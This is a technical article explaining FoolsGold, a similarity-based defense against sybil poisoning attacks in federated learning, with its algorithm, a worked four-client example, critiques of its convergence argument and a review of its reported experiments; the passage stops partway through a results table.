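# Similarity-based sybil detection in federated learning

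## Federated learning, poisoning and sybils

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many devices or organisations hold and do not share. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines these results into a shared model. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check that a client trained on anything genuine. If clients can join and leave freely, the server also may not know whether two of them belong to the same person. An attacker can therefore register many fake clients, or sybils, and have them all push the model toward the same error. Similarity-based sybil detection is a family of defenses against this attack in which the server compares clients' contributions and gives less weight to those that are too similar.

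### One round of training

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning with phones in mind. The photos and typed messages on phones are good training data for image and language models, but phone owners have good reasons not to upload them.

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$. Each of these clients runs stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on its own examples: it draws a small random batch, computes which change in the parameters would reduce the model's error on that batch, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. It then returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server takes a weighted average:

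$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total for the clients in the round, so a client with twice the data counts twice as much. Work on attacks usually writes the rule in terms of the update, the vector of parameter changes $\Delta_{k,t} = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ that a client sends in one round. Since the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the result is the same:

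$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_{k,t}$$

In FedSGD, each client takes a single gradient step per round. Federated averaging (FedAvg) reduces communication by having clients take many local steps before reporting back. In one test by McMahan and colleagues, a small neural network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, but as few as 18 rounds of FedAvg.

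That test used IID (independent and identically distributed) data, meaning that every client draws from the same distribution. A client's average error is then, in expectation, the error over everybody's data. When distributions differ between clients, the data are non-IID, and one client's error can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the error over everybody's data. Phone data are non-IID almost by nature, because each phone reflects its owner's habits. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between differences in labels (hospitals specialise in different diseases), in features (phones in the city and in the countryside photograph different things) and in the quantity of data.

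McMahan and colleagues tested FedAvg on clients with dissimilar data by sorting MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, by digit and dividing it so that most of their 100 clients held only two different digits. FedAvg still reached 99% accuracy, though it needed more rounds, 173 at best. Training can therefore succeed even when honest clients send updates that point in quite different directions, and a server that works with such clients has to allow for this.

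### Poisoning

The protocol does not prevent a client from sending a dishonest update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client that knows what the others are sending can make the average equal any vector $U$. With $n$ equally weighted clients, it sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other updates, which cancels those updates and leaves an average of $U$.

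Such an update will often be very large, however, and a server can screen for unusual size. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) therefore sets scaled-up updates aside and concentrates on less conspicuous poisoning. One such attack is label flipping, in which the attacker trains on examples of one class labeled as another, such as images of 1s labeled as 7s. Another is a backdoor, which makes the model classify any input containing a chosen pattern as the attacker wishes. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) uses a single white pixel in the bottom-right corner of the image as the pattern. In both attacks, the attacker wants errors only on the targeted inputs, since a general loss of accuracy would alert the model's users. The usual measure of success is the attack rate, the share of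 targeted test inputs that the final model classifies as the attacker wishes.

A client that flips labels but otherwise follows the protocol has roughly as much influence as any other client. An attacker who wants more influence without sending outsized updates needs more clients.

The term "sybil" for these extra clients comes from Douceur's 2002 paper. *The Sybil Attack* used it for the forging of multiple identities and credits the name to Brian Zill. The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, which often copy a file or a computation to several remote machines so that no single faulty one can do harm. This protection fails if the machines are really one. Douceur argued that the attack is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. A participant could require every identity to prove its resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle, but an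 attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant could still pass as ten identities. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can pass as any number of identities.

Federated learning has a central server that could check identities when clients register, so Douceur's negative result does not carry over directly. Fung and colleagues assume that the server performs no such check or that the attacker can get around it.

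### Two sybils against ten honest clients

The first experiment in Fung et al. (2018) shows how few sybils an attacker may need. Ten honest clients, each holding the MNIST images of one digit, trained a single-layer softmax classifier for 3,000 rounds. In each round, every client computed one SGD step on 50 random examples. Fung and colleagues then repeated the training with one sybil and again with two. Each sybil's data consisted of 1s labeled as 7s.

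| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Attack rate (1s classified as 7s) | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |

The two sybils were a small minority of the twelve clients, but they outnumbered the only honest client that held any 1s. With one sybil against that one honest client, the model still classified most 1s correctly. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed in either case, as an attacker trying to avoid notice would want.

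The weights $n_k/n$ don't protect the server here because, as Fung and colleagues point out, an attacker can inflate its count of examples by generating more data or copying what it has.

The setting is a favorable one for the attacker. It is more extreme than the two-digit split that McMahan and colleagues used, and if fifty honest clients had held 1s, two sybils would presumably have achieved much less. What carries over to larger systems is the condition that Fung and colleagues draw from it: the attacker has to exert more influence on the targeted class than all the honest clients that hold it. For a rare class that may take very few sybils. For a common one it takes more, and the attacker they have in mind can always register more. (The survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues repeats the 96.2% figure but describes the attack as a backdoor. It was label flipping, with no planted pattern.)

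### Why robust averages end up favoring sybils

A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. Before Fung and colleagues studied sybils, there were already several robust aggregation rules, which replace the average and limit the influence of a minority of outlying updates.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers the rule is meant to withstand. The server uses the update with the lowest score; a variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values clients send for each parameter. The trimmed mean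 drops the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest.

These rules come with proofs that assume conditions a sybil attack can violate. One is a limit on the number of attackers. Krum requires $2f+2<n$, so with ten honest clients its guarantee no longer holds once there are eight sybils. In Yin and colleagues' bounds, the damage grows with the fraction of malicious machines, which an attacker controls if they can register clients at will.

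The other condition is that honest clients draw IID data. When they don't, even a few sybils can be enough to defeat Krum. Consider an idealized case in which ten honest clients hold unrelated data and send updates of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. Two sybils send identical updates, also of length 1 and perpendicular to the rest. The squared distance between the two sybil updates is 0, and between any other pair it is 2. With $n=12$ and $f=2$, well within Krum's limit, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its eight nearest neighbors. An honest update scores $8\times2=16$. A sybil update scores $7\times2=14$ because one of its eight neighbors is the other sybil's update, so Krum selects the sybils' update. Real updates are less regular, but Fung and colleagues (2020) describe the same mechanism for Multi-Krum, which discards honest updates when they vary a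 lot and sybil updates vary less.

Trimming has a related weakness. With ten honest clients, five sybils and $\beta=0.2$, the server drops the three highest and three lowest values for every parameter. If all five sybil values are at the same end, two of them remain. The values dropped at the other end may well include that of the one honest client holding 1s, since its update is likely to oppose theirs most strongly. The median can withstand more sybils, but once sybils that send identical updates make up more than half of the clients, the median equals their value.

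All of these rules look for the center or the tightest cluster of the client updates, on the reasonable assumption that attackers are few and their updates lie far from it. Sybils that share a goal form a tight cluster, and if there are enough of them, they also form the center, so the server treats honest clients as the outliers.

### Similarity as a warning sign

Similarity-based detection treats close agreement between two clients as a reason for suspicion rather than trust. Fung and colleagues observed that honest clients in federated learning tend to have different data, so their updates should point in different directions, while sybils share one objective and their updates should keep pointing toward it. FoolsGold, the defense they built on this premise and the best known of its kind, gives a client less weight the more its updates resemble another client's. Adding sybils therefore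 gives the server more evidence of the attack, whereas it helps the attacker against Krum or the median.

The claim in the 2018 paper is about expected resemblance over the whole of training, so the resemblance may not be obvious in any single round. If clients computed their gradients on all their data every time, two sybils with the same dataset would send identical updates, and the server could catch them by looking for duplicates. With SGD, each client uses a random batch, so even these sybils send different updates, and two honest clients may occasionally send similar ones by chance.

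The premise can fail if honest clients hold similar data or if sybils deliberately vary their updates. It also does not cover a lone attacker, who has no accomplices to resemble.

The damage sybils can do depends on the attacker's knowledge and abilities. Fung and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any update in any round through any number of coordinating sybils that share information. The attacker sees the global model each round and can work out all clients' combined update from how the model changes, but sees neither the honest clients' data nor their individual updates. Registering more sybils does not give the attacker more information, since they all receive the same model. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues instead assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the system, including what honest participants compute, but controls only a bounded share of the participants.

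The 2020 paper classifies sybils by the source of their updates. Clones train on identical datasets, act-alikes train on different datasets toward the same goal, and clowns send synthetic updates composed by an algorithm instead of training. The paper presents FoolsGold as a defense against clones that carry out targeted poisoning, but the sybils in its backdoor experiment are act-alikes by its own definition. Each of them holds its own random subset of MNIST, whereas the sybils in the label-flipping attack all hold the same mislabeled 1s.

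The three types of sybil differ in how much freedom they give an attacker against a server that looks for similar updates. Clones' updates can differ only through the randomness of their batches. Act-alikes' updates can differ as much as their datasets allow while still teaching the model the same error. A clown's update need not resemble any other, as long as the sybils' updates together move the model where the attacker wants.

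Fung and colleagues also classify sybils by how much they coordinate: some act independently, "swarms" synchronize occasionally, and "puppets" synchronize every round. Most of the attacks they found in the literature used no coordination. Finally, they distinguish sybils that stay for the whole of training from "churners" that leave and rejoin, which can prevent a server from linking a client's current updates to its earlier ones.

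## How FoolsGold turns similarity into client weights

In every round, a server that runs FoolsGold gives each client a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the client's update by that weight and adds the result to the model. Fung and colleagues designed the calculation to use only the updates and the model, so it needs no validation data and, unlike Krum, no estimate of how many attackers there are. The method is short (they implemented it in 150 lines of Python), but it needs extra steps because simply penalizing similar clients fails in several ways.

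### Adding up each client's updates

The server starts by computing each client's update history, the sum of everything the client has sent up to the current round $T$:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

FoolsGold compares the sums of each client's updates across rounds because random batches can hide the resemblance between two sybils in any single round, especially if the batches are small. The server can't enforce a minimum batch size, since sybils can ignore it. Over many rounds, the random differences partly cancel, while the part of each sum that points toward the sybils' common goal keeps growing.

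An idealized calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose each sybil's update has a common part of length 1, which points toward the attacker's goal, and a random part of length 3, which is perpendicular to the common part and to every other random part. In a single round, the cosine similarity of two sybils is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, and the server could easily take them for honest clients. After $T$ rounds, the common parts add up to length $T$ but the random parts only to length $3\sqrt{T}$, so the similarity of the two histories is

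$$\frac{T^2}{T^2 + 9T} = \frac{T}{T+9}$$

This is 0.53 after 10 rounds and 0.92 after 100. Two honest clients with unrelated goals have no common part in their updates, so their similarity stays near 0 however long they train. Real updates are messier, partly because the direction toward the attacker's goal changes as the model changes. But in real systems, the server also needs some rounds of evidence before it can tell sybils from honest clients, and the sybils can influence the model in the meantime.

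The history is optional. In most of their experiments, Fung and colleagues turned it off and compared only the current round's updates.

### Choosing which parameters to compare

The server can also compare the histories on only some of the parameters. In MNIST, for example, the edges of the images are almost always black, so the parameters attached to those pixels hardly ever affect a prediction. Sybils could put arbitrary numbers in these entries of their updates to look different from each other without weakening their attack.

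Fung and colleagues distinguish between features that the attacker has to change, features that matter to the model but not to the attack, and features that matter to neither. Because the attack is unknown, the server cannot separate the features the attacker needs from the others that matter to the model. It can try to leave out the irrelevant ones by looking at the size of the parameters in the model's output layer, which produces a score for each class. A parameter close to zero contributes little to any score. The parameters that remain are the indicative features. The server can either drop everything else ("hard" filtering) or give each parameter an importance $s_k$ that depends on its size ("soft" weighting). Either way, it normalizes across classes so that no class dominates the comparison.

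In its usual form, a cosine similarity with such importances is

$$cs_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k s_k H_{i,k} H_{j,k}}{\sqrt{\sum_k s_k H_{i,k}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k s_k H_{j,k}^2}}$$

where $H_{i,k}$ is the entry of client $i$'s history for parameter $k$. If every $s_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. Hard filtering sets each $s_k$ to either 1 or 0.

I see two difficulties with using size as a stand-in for importance, and both concern parameters that the server may wrongly ignore.

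In a deep network, a parameter's size indicates its influence on the prediction only in the output layer. Fung and colleagues therefore compare clients on that layer alone and leave the others for future work. One of their test models, VGGNet11, has 128 million parameters, most of them in earlier layers, and the updates sybils send for those parameters do not affect the sybils' client weights.

The other difficulty is that a filter based on parameter size would at first tend to leave out the parameters used by the single-pixel backdoor. This backdoor works through a corner pixel that is black in ordinary images. Honest training doesn't teach the model to use that pixel, so its parameters tend to stay small until the attack has begun to succeed. The sybils' updates may still agree on other parameters, since all their images are labeled 7.

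### Why direction and not distance

FoolsGold compares updates by the angle between them rather than the distance, which Krum uses, because an attacker can easily change the distance. If one sybil sends an update $u$ and another sends $10u$, the distance between the two is nine times the length of $u$, but their cosine similarity is exactly 1. Length is also a poor way to compare honest clients, because it depends on settings such as the local learning rate, which the server does not control. In addition, two very short updates are close together even when they are perpendicular.

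In the 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues add that an attacker cannot change the direction of an update without making the attack less effective. This is true of a single update but not of a group, because sybils can add perturbations that cancel out when their updates are summed. The 2020 paper claims only that the direction of an update indicates its objective.

FoolsGold ignores the length of updates when it sets client weights, so a client with weight 1 can send an update of any size. The server therefore needs a separate check for outsized updates.

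### The closest match

Once the server has compared every pair of clients, it records the highest similarity that each client has to any other:

$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}$$

Averaging each client's similarities would hide a few sybils among many honest clients. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 in a system with 100 honest clients that resemble no other client, each sybil's average similarity to the other 101 clients is below 0.01, while its maximum is 0.98. Adding a client also never lowers another client's maximum, so an attacker cannot make existing sybils look less suspicious by registering new ones.

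The disadvantage is that resembling just one other client is enough to make an honest client look like a sybil. This is a real risk when some honest clients have data related to the attack. For example, if sybils label 1s as 7s, the honest client that holds the real 7s could easily be mistaken for one, because it also trains the model to answer "7" and handwritten 1s and 7s look somewhat alike.

### Pardoning

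Pardoning is meant to protect such a client. It relies on the fact that although the honest client resembles the sybils, the sybils should resemble each other even more. Whenever client $j$ has a higher maximum than client $i$, the server scales down $i$'s similarity to $j$:

$$\text{if } v_j > v_i: \quad cs_{ij} \leftarrow cs_{ij} \cdot \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

The correction shrinks the honest client's similarity to the sybil but leaves the sybil's similarity to the honest client unchanged. The server uses the original values of $v$ throughout, so the order in which it processes clients does not affect the result.

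If $j$ is the client that $i$ resembles most, then $cs_{ij} = v_i$ and the pardoned similarity is $v_i^2/v_j$. If $j$ is one of two nearly identical sybils, $v_j$ is close to 1, so pardoning roughly squares the similarity: 0.3 becomes 0.09, 0.6 becomes 0.36 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. Pardoning has little effect on a client that resembles the sybils very closely, since 0.95 only falls to 0.90.

Two clients that are each other's closest match have the same maximum similarity, so neither is pardoned with respect to the other. This is the intended result for a pair of sybils, but it also applies to two honest clients with similar data, and to an honest client that is the closest match of a lone attacker. Pardoning can also help some sybils. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and a third has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them, pardoning reduces the third sybil's maximum from 0.8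 to 0.65.

The rule as printed also fails when a client's maximum similarity is negative. Suppose client $i$'s update points slightly away from everyone else's, with $v_i = -0.1$, and its closest match $j$ has $v_j = 0.01$. The ratio $v_i/v_j$ is then $-10$, which turns the similarity of $-0.1$ into $+1$. The most distinctive client would therefore get the similarity score of an exact duplicate. Setting negative similarities to 0 before computing the maxima would prevent this.

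### From similarity to weight

The server now turns each client's highest remaining similarity into a raw weight:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}$$

When it has the raw weights of all clients, it divides each of them by the largest:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i}{\max_k \alpha_k}$$

Both papers' pseudocode divides by the largest weight after the loop over clients, because that weight is not known until the loop ends. Fung and colleagues justify the division by assuming that at least one client is honest, so at least one should keep its full influence. They also want a system without attackers to train as it would without the defense. For example, if four honest clients are similar enough that each has a raw weight of 0.4, the division restores all four weights to 1.

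The assumption that one client is honest doesn't quite justify dividing by the largest weight, because the client that gets full weight is the most distinctive one, which could be a lone attacker. The division also makes every client's weight depend on who else is taking part, so a group of similar honest clients can lose weight when a more distinctive client is present.

At this point the sybils' weights are small, but they are usually not zero, because even sybils with the same data rarely have a similarity of exactly 1. An attacker could compensate with numbers: if each sybil has a weight of 0.02, fifty of them count as much as one honest client. At the other end, honest clients with a low but positive similarity lose a little influence for no good reason. The last step therefore pushes weights toward 0 or 1 with the logit function, the logarithm of the ratio between a number and its difference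 from 1:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server then clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Fung and colleagues call the factor $\kappa$ the confidence parameter and use $\kappa = 1$ in their experiments.

With $\kappa = 1$, the result is 0 when the logarithm equals $-0.5$, that is, when

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} = e^{-0.5}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-0.5}}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.38$$

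It is 1 when the logarithm equals $0.5$, which gives $\alpha_i = e^{0.5}/(1+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.62$. Every client with a rescaled weight below 0.38 thus loses all its influence, and every client above 0.62 keeps all of it. Between the two thresholds, the final weight rises steeply:

| Rescaled weight | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 |
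| 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.65 | 1 |

The client with the largest raw weight always has a rescaled weight of exactly 1, which makes the fraction in the logit divide by zero. The logit tends to infinity as the rescaled weight approaches 1, so clipping would give 1, but a program has to handle this case separately.

If at least one client is not similar to any other, the largest raw weight is about 1 and the thresholds apply directly to similarities. A client has full influence if its highest similarity, after any pardoning, is below 0.38, and no influence if it is above 0.62. In the idealized calculation with update histories, where two sybils had similarity $T/(T+9)$ after $T$ rounds, the sybils would keep their full weight for the first five rounds and their weight would reach zero in round 15.

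### Applying the weights

The server multiplies each client's current update by its final weight and adds everything to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_{i,t}$$

The weight applies only to the client's update in the current round, though it may be based on the client's whole history. The server computes new weights each round and never expels a client. A client with weight 0 still takes part, and the server keeps adding its updates to its history.

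Unlike the rule for federated averaging, this rule has no factor $n_k/n$ for the number of examples a client holds. A sybil therefore gains nothing by claiming to have more data, but an honest client with more data gets no extra influence for it either. The weights also don't add up to one, so the server computes a sum rather than an average. With ten clients at full weight, the model moves ten times as far as it would under an equally weighted average of the same updates. Someone who adds FoolsGold to an existing system would have to reduce the clients' learning rate or divide the sum.

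### An example with four clients

Consider two honest clients, A and B, and two sybils. Their similarities are as follows:

| | A | B | Each sybil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.05 |
| Each sybil | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.98 (to the other sybil) |

A's closest matches are the sybils, so $v_A = 0.30$. B's closest match is A, so $v_B = 0.10$. Each sybil's closest match is the other sybil, so $v = 0.98$ for both.

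Since the sybils have a higher maximum than A, the server reduces A's similarity to them to $0.30 \times 0.30/0.98 \approx 0.09$. It leaves A's similarity to B at 0.10, because B's maximum is lower than A's. A's highest similarity is now 0.10, so its raw weight is 0.90. The server pardons B relative to every other client. B's similarity to A falls to $0.10 \times 0.10/0.30 \approx 0.033$ and its similarity to the sybils falls to about 0.005, so its raw weight is 0.967. The server does not pardon the sybils, so their raw weight is $1 - 0.98 = 0.02$.

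| | Highest similarity before pardoning | After pardoning | Raw weight | Rescaled weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.931 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 1 | 1 |
| Each sybil | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0 |

For A, the logit step gives $\ln(0.931/0.069) + 0.5 \approx 3.1$, which the server clips to 1. For each sybil, it gives about $-3.4$, which the server clips to 0. Without the logit step, each sybil would have kept a weight of 0.021, and 48 such sybils would have had as much total weight as B.

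Pardoning raised A's raw weight from 0.70 to 0.90 but didn't change its final weight. Without pardoning, A's rescaled weight would have been $0.70/0.90 \approx 0.78$, still above 0.62. Pardoning matters when A is more similar to the sybils. If their similarity to A is 0.6 and all else is unchanged, A's final weight is 0.28 without pardoning and 1 with it. At 0.7, pardoning raises A's final weight from 0 to 0.53. Fung and colleagues tested the method with individual steps removed and likewise found that removing pardoning hurt honest clients.

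### The convergence argument

In an appendix to both the 2018 and 2020 versions of their paper, Fung and colleagues argue that training with FoolsGold converges, even though weights that change every round could in principle prevent this. Their theorem gives a rate of $O(1/T^2)$ over $T$ rounds, meaning that the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as some constant divided by $T^2$.

The idea is to reduce the problem to ordinary SGD. If the weights of all sybils go to 0 and the weights of all honest clients go to 1, then training eventually proceeds as if only the honest clients were participating, and any convergence result for SGD applies. It remains to show that the weights behave this way.

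For the sybils, the appendix defines a client's ideal gradient as the vector that leads from the initial model $w_0$ to the best model for that client's own data. All sybils have the same goal, so by definition they have the same ideal gradient $g_m$. As training continues, each sybil's history is supposed to approach $g_m + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is an error caused by the honest clients' contributions. The histories then become more and more alike, until their similarity passes the threshold at which the logit step returns 0. (The text has the similarity staying "below" this threshold, but the formulas require it to be above.)

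The argument in the appendix relies on the assumption that the ideal gradients of any two honest clients are dissimilar enough for the logit step to return 1. With $\kappa = 1$, their similarity can be at most about 0.38.

The convergence rate in this argument is doubtful. Standard results for SGD with noisy gradients give an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ on convex problems and $1/T$ on strongly convex ones, and the constant learning rate that the appendix assumes generally leaves some error that never goes away. The sybils' histories also become alike only if $\epsilon$ is small compared with $g_m$ or nearly the same for every sybil. The appendix doesn't bound $\epsilon$ or show that either condition holds.

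The threshold for sybils also leaves out the division by the largest weight. For example, if two sybils have a similarity of 0.65, above the 0.62 threshold, and the largest raw weight is 0.7, the sybils' raw weight of 0.35 becomes 0.5 after rescaling, and they keep half their influence. If honest clients have raw weights of at least 0.62, as the appendix's assumption is meant to ensure, the sybils' similarity has to exceed about 0.77 before the server is certain to reject them.

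The assumption about honest clients covers only their similarity to each other. In the four-client example where A's similarity to the sybils is 0.7, A and B easily satisfy the assumption, yet A loses almost half its weight. An honest client in A's position therefore has less influence on the final model than the theorem implies.

The role of $\kappa$ is also unclear. The 2018 paper states that choosing $\kappa$ according to how data are distributed among clients can guarantee convergence, but a server that cannot see its clients' data would have to guess the right value. The thresholds in the appendix also match the algorithm's formula only when $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 2$, the formula gives a weight of 0 below 0.38 and a weight of 1 above 0.5, whereas the appendix implies thresholds of 0.27 and 0.73. Raising $\kappa$ therefore narrows the range of intermediate weights under the formula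 but widens it under the appendix's thresholds. The experiments are unaffected because they all use $\kappa = 1$.

Even a repaired convergence proof would not show that FoolsGold is secure, because a poisoned model can converge too. The argument that the sybils' weights go to 0 does bear on security, but it assumes that all sybils pursue one goal in the same way and that their histories therefore converge. This excludes sybils that deliberately vary their updates, as well as lone attackers. The result also describes only the limit of long training and does not bound the harm that sybils can do before the server has enough evidence against them. Fung and colleagues do not present the appendix as a security proof, and they use experiments to support their claim that FoolsGold limits the influence of sybils.

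## What FoolsGold's authors tested and found

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold by dividing public datasets among simulated clients. The first version of their 2018 paper covers label flipping on three datasets with simple classifiers. A later version and the 2020 paper, which share most of their experiments, add backdoors and a face-recognition task with deep networks.

### The simulated clients

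| Dataset | Content | Examples | Classes | Features | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10 | 784 | Softmax classifier |
| VGGFace2 | Photos of faces | 7,380 | 10 | 150,528 | SqueezeNet1.1 or VGGNet11 |
| KDDCup99 | Records of network traffic | 494,020 | 23 | 41 | Softmax classifier |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,500 | 50 | 10,000 | Softmax classifier |

The softmax classifiers have a single layer with one parameter for each combination of class and feature, or 7,840 parameters for MNIST and 943 for KDDCup99. The two face-recognition networks are much larger, but both had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. Class sizes in KDDCup99 range from 5 examples to over 280,000.

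By default, each class belonged to one honest client, so there were 10 honest clients for MNIST and VGGFace2, 23 for KDDCup99 and 50 for Amazon. Training took 3,000 rounds with batches of 50 on MNIST and KDDCup99, 500 rounds with batches of 8 on VGGFace2, and 100 rounds with batches of 10 on Amazon. Fung and colleagues report averages over five runs.

This division of the data suits FoolsGold very well, and for MNIST one can calculate how well. In a softmax classifier, an example $x$ with label $y$ changes the parameters of class $k$ in proportion to

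$$(\mathbb{1}[k=y] - p_k)\,x$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives to class $k$, and $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. Suppose all parameters start at zero, so that every $p_k$ is 0.1. The cosine similarity of two clients' first updates is then the cosine similarity of their average images multiplied by a factor that depends on the labels: 1 if the two clients use the same label and $-1/9$ if they use different ones. Pixel values are never negative, so the similarity of the average images lies between 0 and 1. Two honest clients with different digits therefore have a similarity between $-0.11$ and 0, while two sybils that both label 1s as 7s have a similarity close to 1. The numbers change as the model learns, but the server starts with an almost ideal contrast between sybils and honest clients.

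### Attacks by groups of sybils

Fung and colleagues used five standard attacks:

- one malicious client, on all datasets
- five sybils with the same goal, on all datasets
- five groups of five sybils, each group attacking different classes, on MNIST, VGGFace2 and Amazon
- five simultaneous attacks on KDDCup99 that label different kinds of malicious traffic as normal
- 990 sybils against the ten honest MNIST clients

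(They describe the KDDCup99 attackers as five sybils in one place and as five groups of sybils in another.)

FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, with the lone attacker as the main exception. In the slides of their 2020 talk, Fung and colleagues give figures for two of the datasets:

| | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack rate | VGGFace2 accuracy | VGGFace2 attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 91% | – | 75% | – |
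| No attack, FoolsGold | 92% | – | 78% | – |
| 5 sybils, FoolsGold | 91% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 990 sybils, FoolsGold | 91% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1 attacker, FoolsGold | 74% | 23% | 62% | 44% |

Without an attack, FoolsGold did not reduce accuracy. The slight increase may be due to chance or to the larger steps the model takes when the server adds updates instead of averaging them.

The result with 990 sybils is less impressive than it sounds because all of them carry out the same attack. Each sybil therefore has hundreds of near-duplicates, and one close match is enough for FoolsGold to reduce a client's weight. Reducing the weights all the way to zero is harder and requires the logit step.

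FoolsGold's success on MNIST did not depend on which digits the sybils targeted. When Fung and colleagues had five sybils attack every combination of true and false label, the highest attack rate was 2%.

### Comparison with other defenses

To compare FoolsGold with robust aggregation rules, Fung and colleagues again used ten honest MNIST clients, each with images of a single digit, and raised the number of sybils from 0 to 9. They tested FoolsGold, plain averaging, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean (with $\beta$ at 10% and 20%). They set Multi-Krum's parameter $f$ to the exact number of sybils, which a real server would not know.

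In the label-flipping attack, plain averaging failed as soon as the sybils outnumbered the one honest client that held 1s. Multi-Krum did especially badly because it discarded honest clients. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of sybils grew. FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils. The results were broadly the same for the backdoor attack. Each sybil held a different random set of images, but the sybils were still easy to recognize because they labeled every image as a 7.

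FoolsGold worked about equally well with FedSGD and FedAvg, so Fung and colleagues used FedSGD in all further experiments.

The comparison puts the other rules at a disadvantage, because only one honest client opposes the sybils on the targeted class. In the first version of their 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum with IID data, the setting it was designed for. They report that it withstands up to 33% attackers and fails above that. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence against robust rules when sybils are numerous or honest clients have very different data, but much less evidence about systems with a few sybils and many honest clients whose data partly overlap.

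In the 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues also tested Reject on Negative Influence (RONI), in which the server checks each update on a validation set and rejects it if it makes the model worse. The server had 10,000 validation images covering all ten digits, and five sybils labeled 1s as 7s. Every client except the honest holder of 1s received a negative score. An update that teaches the model one digit tends to make it worse at the other nine, so RONI could not separate the sybils from most honest clients. This result also depends heavily on giving each client a single digit.

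Fung and colleagues did not test FoolsGold against training inflation, a sybil attack they introduced in 2020, and their claims for FoolsGold cover only targeted poisoning. In training inflation, sybils disturb the model so that the server's criterion for ending training is never met. Five sybils could prolong training for as long as they liked when ten honest clients shared IID data. Multi-Krum prevented this when $f$ was larger than the number of sybils, but not when $f=2$.

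### The lone attacker

FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker because it detects attackers by their similarity to one another, and a lone attacker has no accomplices. Accuracy also suffers because a client that labels 1s as 7s most closely matches the honest client with the real 7s. In the calculation for the first round, these two are the only clients with a positive similarity, because only they use the same label. Each is the other's closest match, so pardoning does not separate them and they receive the same weight. The server then cannot reduce the attacker's influence without also reducing the honest client's.

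On MNIST, FoolsGold's reduction in the attack rate wasn't worth the loss in accuracy. It lowered the attack rate to 23%, compared with 35.9% in the earlier experiment with one attacker and no defense, but accuracy was only 74%. Overall accuracy in the undefended experiment works out to about 86%, since the damage there was mostly confined to 1s. The slides don't list the digits involved, but if the two experiments are comparable, the server would have had a more accurate model without FoolsGold.

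With a single backdoor client, Fung and colleagues measured an attack rate of 0, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely recognized 7s. The backdoor client labels images of all digits as 7s, and their average probably resembles an average 7 more closely than an average 1 does. If so, the server would have given both the attacker and the honest holder of 7s a weight near zero, stopping the attack at the expense of a whole class. (In the KDDCup99 experiment with a lone attacker, the server also wrongly penalized an honest client.)

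Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a method that can handle a small, known number of attackers. They tried this with Multi-Krum, setting $f=1$, on MNIST. Five sybils attacked at the same time as a lone client that sent the vector leading straight to the attacker's preferred model. Fung and colleagues obtained these results:

| | Accuracy | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 69.9% | 0.10% |
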